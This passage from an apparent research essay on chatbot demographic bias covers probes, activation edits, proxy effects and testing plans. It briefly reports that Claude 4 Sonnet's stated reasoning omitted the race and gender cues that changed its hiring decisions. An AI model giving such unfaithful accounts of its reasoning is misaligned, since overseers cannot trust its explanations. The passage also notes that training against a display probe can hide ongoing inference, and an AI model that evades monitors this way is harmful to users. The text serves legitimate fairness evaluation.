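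Preference pairs have a related problem, because a probe on the user's message gives the same reading for every reply to it and so can't rank the replies. The probe would have to run on the replies instead. One untested possibility is to show a frozen copy of the model only the reply, without the user's messages, and give a higher reward when a probe on the copy can't predict the user's gender. This would directly train the text the user receives. It would need exceptions for questions where the answer should depend on gender, such as those about pregnancy.

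It is also less obvious which readings the penalty should aim for. A lower reading for toxicity or dishonesty is better, but a lower reading for "female" just means that the model assumes everyone is a man. The penalty has to push readings towards the middle or make them the same for everyone. A model can come close to the second aim by making the same assumption about nearly all its users, as Qwen3-Omni does.

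Weakening a model's representation of an attribute may not reduce its bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) fine-tuned a model to recognize "black" and "white" as words about race in a word-association test, and the model's implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. A model that doesn't represent race may also fail to detect its own stereotyping. The test concerned words in a prompt rather than the user's race, but it suggests that removing such a representation could do harm.

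A probe that works in one setting may miss the attribute in another. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) found that a seemingly harmless edit to a prompt's template could change how a model represented race. A penalty applied to job applications might therefore have no effect on medical questions. It could also affect more than the developer intended. Yan and colleagues removed the internal signal of one cue about the user while the model was running, which often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. But whether this also disturbed the model's response to other cues depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

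Whether new probes should still work after training depends on the developer's goal. After the honesty training, new probes could still read dishonesty almost perfectly, and the researchers counted that as a success because they wanted to keep monitoring it. If new probes could still read gender, a developer who had promised to remove it would have failed, but one who had promised only equal treatment would have a reason to welcome the result, since a readable attribute makes later unequal treatment easier to trace.

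Neither developer should use the same probe for training and for display. If the training penalty uses the same probe as the user's dashboard, training will push the dashboard towards "unknown" even if the chatbot is still guessing about the user. The developer should refit the display probe after training and check it against the model's revealed beliefs.

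## Testing whether the bias has moved elsewhere

Removing a chatbot's estimate of its users' incomes does not guarantee that rich and poor users get equally good answers. Income is correlated with what people ask about and how they write. Suppose a chatbot gives curt replies to people who write without capital letters, and poorer people write that way more often. Poorer users will then get more curt replies even if the network contains no estimate of their income, because the writing habit acts as a proxy for it.

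### Proxies in hiring and admissions

Simpler systems had this problem before today's chatbots existed. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied classifiers that have to treat two groups more equally. These classifiers use gender during training but do not get it as an input when deciding about a new applicant.

Let z be the attribute and x everything else in the application. If z can be calculated exactly from x, as z = g(x), then withholding z changes nothing, because the rule f(x, g(x)) makes the same decisions as a rule f(x, z) that uses the attribute openly. More often, x reveals z only in part, and the classifier then favours people who look typical of one group, whether or not they belong to it.

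Lipton and colleagues illustrated this with invented hiring data in which past employers had looked only at experience. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so employers had hired more men. Women also had longer hair, which employers had ignored. A classifier trained to equalize men's and women's hiring rates without using gender as an input did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whom that rule would have rejected.

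The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. To simulate discrimination, the researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other details in an application predicted gender only weakly (AUROC 0.59). The equalizing classifier changed 43 test applicants from "admit" to "reject", including 5 women whose details resembled those of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the classifier favoured applicants in sub-fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A measure meant to help women could therefore harm a woman who wanted to study machine learning.

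Lipton and colleagues would rather use gender openly, with a separate pass mark for each group, which keeps the ranking within each group intact. In the admissions data, this could make women's admission rate equal to men's while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. The classifier without gender never got women's rate above 77.6% of men's. The law may not allow separate pass marks in hiring, but the result is still a reason for chatbot developers to keep some record of gender for testing, even if the model must not use it.

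### A worked example

In an invented example, a chatbot serves two equally large groups of users, one worse off and one better off. It gives curt answers to the worse-off users 50% of the time and to the better-off users 10% of the time. The rate depends only on the chatbot's estimate of a user's income, which is always right. Of the worse-off users, 80% habitually leave out capital letters, compared with 20% of the better-off users, but so far the habit itself doesn't affect the answers.

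The developer now removes income from the model and fine-tunes it on its old conversations, which still contain the curt answers. The habit is the only remaining clue to who used to get them, so the model learns the average rate for people with and without it:

- Of the people with the habit, 80% are worse off, so the rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.
- Of the people without it, 20% are worse off, so the rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%.

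| Users | Share of all users | Curt answers before | Curt answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse off, with the habit | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| Worse off, without it | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Better off, with the habit | 10% | 10% | 42% |
| Better off, without it | 40% | 10% | 18% |

The worse-off group as a whole now gets curt answers 37.2% of the time (0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 18%), and the better-off group 22.8% of the time. The gap has fallen from 40 points to 14.4, which is a real improvement. But the overall rate of curt answers is still 30%, and better-off users with the habit now get more than four times as many as before.

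The remaining gap of about 14 points is the effect of the habit (42% − 18% = 24 points) multiplied by the difference in how common it is (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). More proxies would widen the gap. With three such habits, each occurring independently of one another within each group, it would be about 26 points, and a long conversation contains far more than three clues.

A new probe could still predict income with 80% accuracy from the habit alone. A word counter could do the same, so a developer who compared the two might dismiss the probe's result as harmless.

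Treating users differently based on a proxy can be fair. Someone who writes in two-word messages may well want short replies. The habit in this example doesn't justify different treatment, since the original model ignored it and the new one uses it only because it predicts who used to get curt answers.

The fine-tuning created the new proxy. If a developer only edits activations while the model runs, the model can't learn a substitute. The model can still respond to proxies that already affected its answers, and the edit can disturb later layers in unplanned ways. Training against a probe adds the risk that the model learns to use a cue it previously ignored.

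### What a paired-prompt test misses

The usual way to look for bias is a *paired-prompt test*, which compares a model's answers to two prompts that differ in only one cue about the user. The developer might add "I earn $20,000 a year" to one copy of a request and "I earn $200,000 a year" to the other. The original model answers 50% of the low-income prompts curtly, compared with 10% of the high-income prompts.

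After the change, the test shows no difference. Both prompts in a pair contain the same request in the same style, so either both have the habit or neither does. The test correctly shows that stating an income no longer matters, but a developer who used it to measure how the two groups fare would report a gap of zero when the true gap is 14.4 points. Changing the capital letters instead would reveal a difference of 24 points, but the developer would have to think of trying it.

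The choice of cue matters just as much with real models. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had broken the law, in cases chosen because race and gender should make no difference. They signalled race through an explicit statement, a first name, African American English or an earlier conversation.

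In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two of these cues gave clearly opposite results, with one suggesting that Black users got higher salaries or more positive answers and another suggesting that white users did. A test with a single cue gave a different direction for the gap than the majority of cues did in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but a developer who tests only names could easily reach a different conclusion from one who tests only dialect.

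OLMo 2's answers may vary with dialect without the model inferring anything about the user. When Tonneau and colleagues asked it to guess the user's race from prompts in African American English, it never answered "Black", yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. The model may still have inferred race, since the tests of revealed beliefs showed that a direct question can miss an inference. But if dialect affects the answers directly, removing race from the user model would not remove the difference.

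Stated and implied cues can have opposite effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models refused more often when the prompt stated that the user was Black, but hardly ever refused when the prompt was written in a dialect associated with Black speakers. The answers to the dialect prompts were also less sanitized. If a developer pooled the results from both kinds of prompt, the two effects could partly cancel out.

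One reason may be that the network uses partly different components to process the two kinds of cue. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, compared hospital notes that stated a patient's race with notes that only hinted at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found neurons linked to each kind of cue, with some overlap. In cases where a model had guessed a patient's race wrongly from hints, they then reversed the effect of selected neurons. Reversing the neurons linked to explicit racial terms eliminated each model's most common mistake, while reversing those linked to hints left some of it, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. Two of the models had made that mistake fewer than 30 times, so the comparison is rough.

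### Two tests of the same bias

*Alignment* is the training that makes a raw language model helpful and discourages harmful answers. It can make a model look less biased on one test and more biased on another, even though it isn't designed to remove an attribute. *Aligned but Blind* compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. An explicit test measured how far the model agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or other negative things. In an implicit test, the model had to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

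Alignment cut biased answers on the explicit test from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised them from 64.1% to 91.4% on the implicit test, where random matching would give 50%. A developer who ran only the explicit test would have concluded that alignment had greatly reduced the bias.

According to the paper, the aligned model treats "black" and "white" in the matching task as colours, so its training against racist answers has no effect there. The researchers tested this explanation on the smaller Llama 3 8B by taking the activations for the two words from a prompt that was plainly about race and inserting them into the matching task. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports the explanation but leaves the rate well above 50%. The test used only about 40 prompts for each kind of association.

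These results are for the words "black" and "white". With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned 70B model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time. The researchers also count as biased any pairing that someone could plausibly read as racial, so part of the 91.4% may come from ordinary associations with the colour. The results therefore don't show that alignment makes a chatbot treat Black users worse, but they do show that improvement on one test of a bias doesn't guarantee improvement on others.

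A remedy may also work mainly on the test that supplied its data. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) steered six chatbots along a direction computed from 110 examples in BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. When the prompt contained no worked examples, accuracy on BBQ rose by 11 to 25 percentage points. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences, a score of 50 would mean no preference. The chatbots' scores started at 68 to 71 and improved by at most 1.5 points.

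Some edits meant to reduce bias can reverse or increase it. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) switched off the neurons that reacted most to a change of demographic group. Switching off more neurons did not steadily reduce the bias and could reverse its direction. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions in Gemma-2-9B by removing selected features, without making the model worse at recognizing groups from names. But when they chose features the same way for stereotypes about education, removing those features increased overall bias.

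### Removing gender from a recommender

In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called FairGap to test an edit on recommendations. They gave a model a list of films or books that a user had liked and asked for ten more. Each request came in two versions that differed only in whether they described the user as a woman or a man.

The researchers scored the difference between the two lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), giving more weight to the top places. They also measured the internal difference between the two versions as 1 minus the cosine similarity between their activations, averaged over four layers. Then they removed the gender direction from the five layers where the versions differed most and ran the requests again.

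| Model and task | Pairs | Internal difference | Difference between lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 10,000 | 0.00324 → 0.00194 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 6,040 | 0.00683 → 0.00092 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 6,040 | 0.00108 → 0.00014 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

The internal difference fell about sevenfold in one film case and eightfold in the other, but only 1.7-fold for books, although the paper describes the range as three- to eightfold. The lists became less alike in all three cases, and for Qwen3-32B the difference between the lists more than doubled. The paper also reports results for three further conditions, but those were estimated rather than measured.

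Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the increases. The models always picked the most probable next token, so repeating a run should give the same lists. The averages also cover thousands of users, which keeps their standard errors small. For a score between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over 6,040 pairs can't exceed 0.5/√6,040 ≈ 0.006. The limit for the difference between two such averages is about 0.009, and the smallest increase in the table, 0.099, is more than ten times that.

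It is much less certain that the extra difference has anything to do with gender. Removing the direction may have made the models unstable, so that changing any word in the request would now change the lists. Lu and colleagues suggest that the edit disrupted the recommendations. They did not remove a random direction for comparison or try a neutral change of wording, such as replacing "The user is a person" with "The user is an individual". They also do not report whether the recommendations were still good after the edit. If a neutral change altered the lists just as much, the cause would be damage to the model, not bias that had moved.

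The score also shows only that two lists differ, not that either is worse. Still, the experiment gives clear reason not to use internal measurements as evidence of equal treatment. Even before the edit, larger internal differences between users did not reliably come with larger differences between their lists. Averaged over six models, the correlation was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the attribute and the type of recommendation. Yan and colleagues had found a much closer link for some conversational cues, so the strength of the link evidently varies a lot with the setting.

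### An edit that reduced hiring bias

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with a similar edit. They asked models whether to interview job candidates, and submitted each CV under names and pronouns that suggested different races and genders. The models showed almost no bias when given a bare prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompt also included realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

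The models' explanations did not reveal this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's name and pronouns changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Reading a model's stated reasons therefore cannot replace comparing its decisions.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models while they ran. At every layer and token, they moved the activations along the race and gender directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The bias usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. They had computed the directions from a separate set of short invented scenarios, so the edit generalized well beyond the data used to derive it.

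They also tested a proxy for race by removing the names from the CVs and adding membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit reduced this bias to below 2.5 points too. The researchers acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige and region. But directions built from explicit racial cues would be unlikely to remove so much of the effect if race had played no part in it.

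The edit lowered scores on MMLU, the general exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It had a larger side effect on the decisions. With realistic details in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but that can't explain all of this increase. Closing a 12-point racial gap and a 12-point gender gap entirely by raising the lower groups would lift the average by only about 12 points, and the actual rise was 13.5, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone.

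Several differences between the two studies could explain why one edit reduced bias and the other made answers less alike. Lu and colleagues removed the gender direction outright, and Karvonen and Marks had found in early trials that doing this severely impaired the Gemma-3 models. A list of ten titles also changes more easily than a yes-or-no answer.

The studies also measured different things. Karvonen and Marks compared the acceptance rates of two groups, while Lu and colleagues counted every difference between paired answers, regardless of direction. If 100 CVs are each submitted under a Black-sounding and a white-sounding name, and the name changes 10 decisions, always in favour of the Black candidate, the gap in acceptance rates is 10 points. If an edit then makes the model erratic, so that the name changes 30 decisions, 15 in each direction, the gap falls to zero even though the name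 affects three times as many decisions. Nothing suggests that this happened in the hiring experiments, but ruling it out would require reporting both numbers.

### A test plan

The developer should keep a copy of the original model and run every test on both versions. Any change to a model can have side effects, so the tests should also include a control, either a copy fine-tuned without the penalty or one with a random direction removed.

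Paired prompts are the easiest place to start. For each attribute, the prompts should include a stated cue and several implied ones, such as names, dialect, topics and earlier conversations. At least some of these cues should not have been used to build the remedy. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues, because a single average can hide opposite effects. The developer should also include pairs that differ only in neutral wording. If 20% of answers change with a neutral edit and 22% with a change of gender, most of the apparent gender effect is instability.

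Paired prompts measure a cue's effect but not how often real users produce it, so the next test compares outcomes by group, using real conversations from volunteers who have reported their own age, gender, income and so on. People in different groups ask about different things, so each conversation should end with the same added request, as in Neplenbroek and colleagues' salary test.

Detecting a small gap requires a large sample. In the worked example, about 155 conversations per group would be enough to detect the gap between 37.2% and 22.8% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a gap between 30% and 27% would take about 3,500 per group.

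If a gap remains, the developer can split each group by a suspected proxy, as in the table of curt answers. If worse-off and better-off people with the habit get curt answers at the same rate, and people without it get them at a lower rate, the habit explains the gap. If the groups still differ among people who share the habit, the model is responding to something else, perhaps another proxy or a hidden trace of income. The table also shows that the rate of curt answers rose from 10% to 42% for some better-off users. A comparison of group averages would miss this increase and show the gap narrowing by 25.6 points.

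Finding a proxy that nobody suspected is harder. One approach is to run the same conversations through the old and new models, find the users whose answers got worse, and look for what those users have in common. This search may find chance patterns, so the developer should confirm any candidate proxy with new paired prompts.

Finally, the developer needs to measure how good the answers are, because a gap can close when everyone gets worse ones. Questions with known answers are the easiest to score, as in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' biography test, which *Safer for Whom?* (2026) adapts to study how chatbots handle eating disorders. For open-ended advice, human judges should rate the replies without knowing the user's group. The developer should report each group's score as well as the difference between them. Unlike an employer with a limited number of jobs, a chatbot can give any number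 of people a good answer, so the target in the worked example should be at most 10% curt answers for both groups, not an equal 30%.
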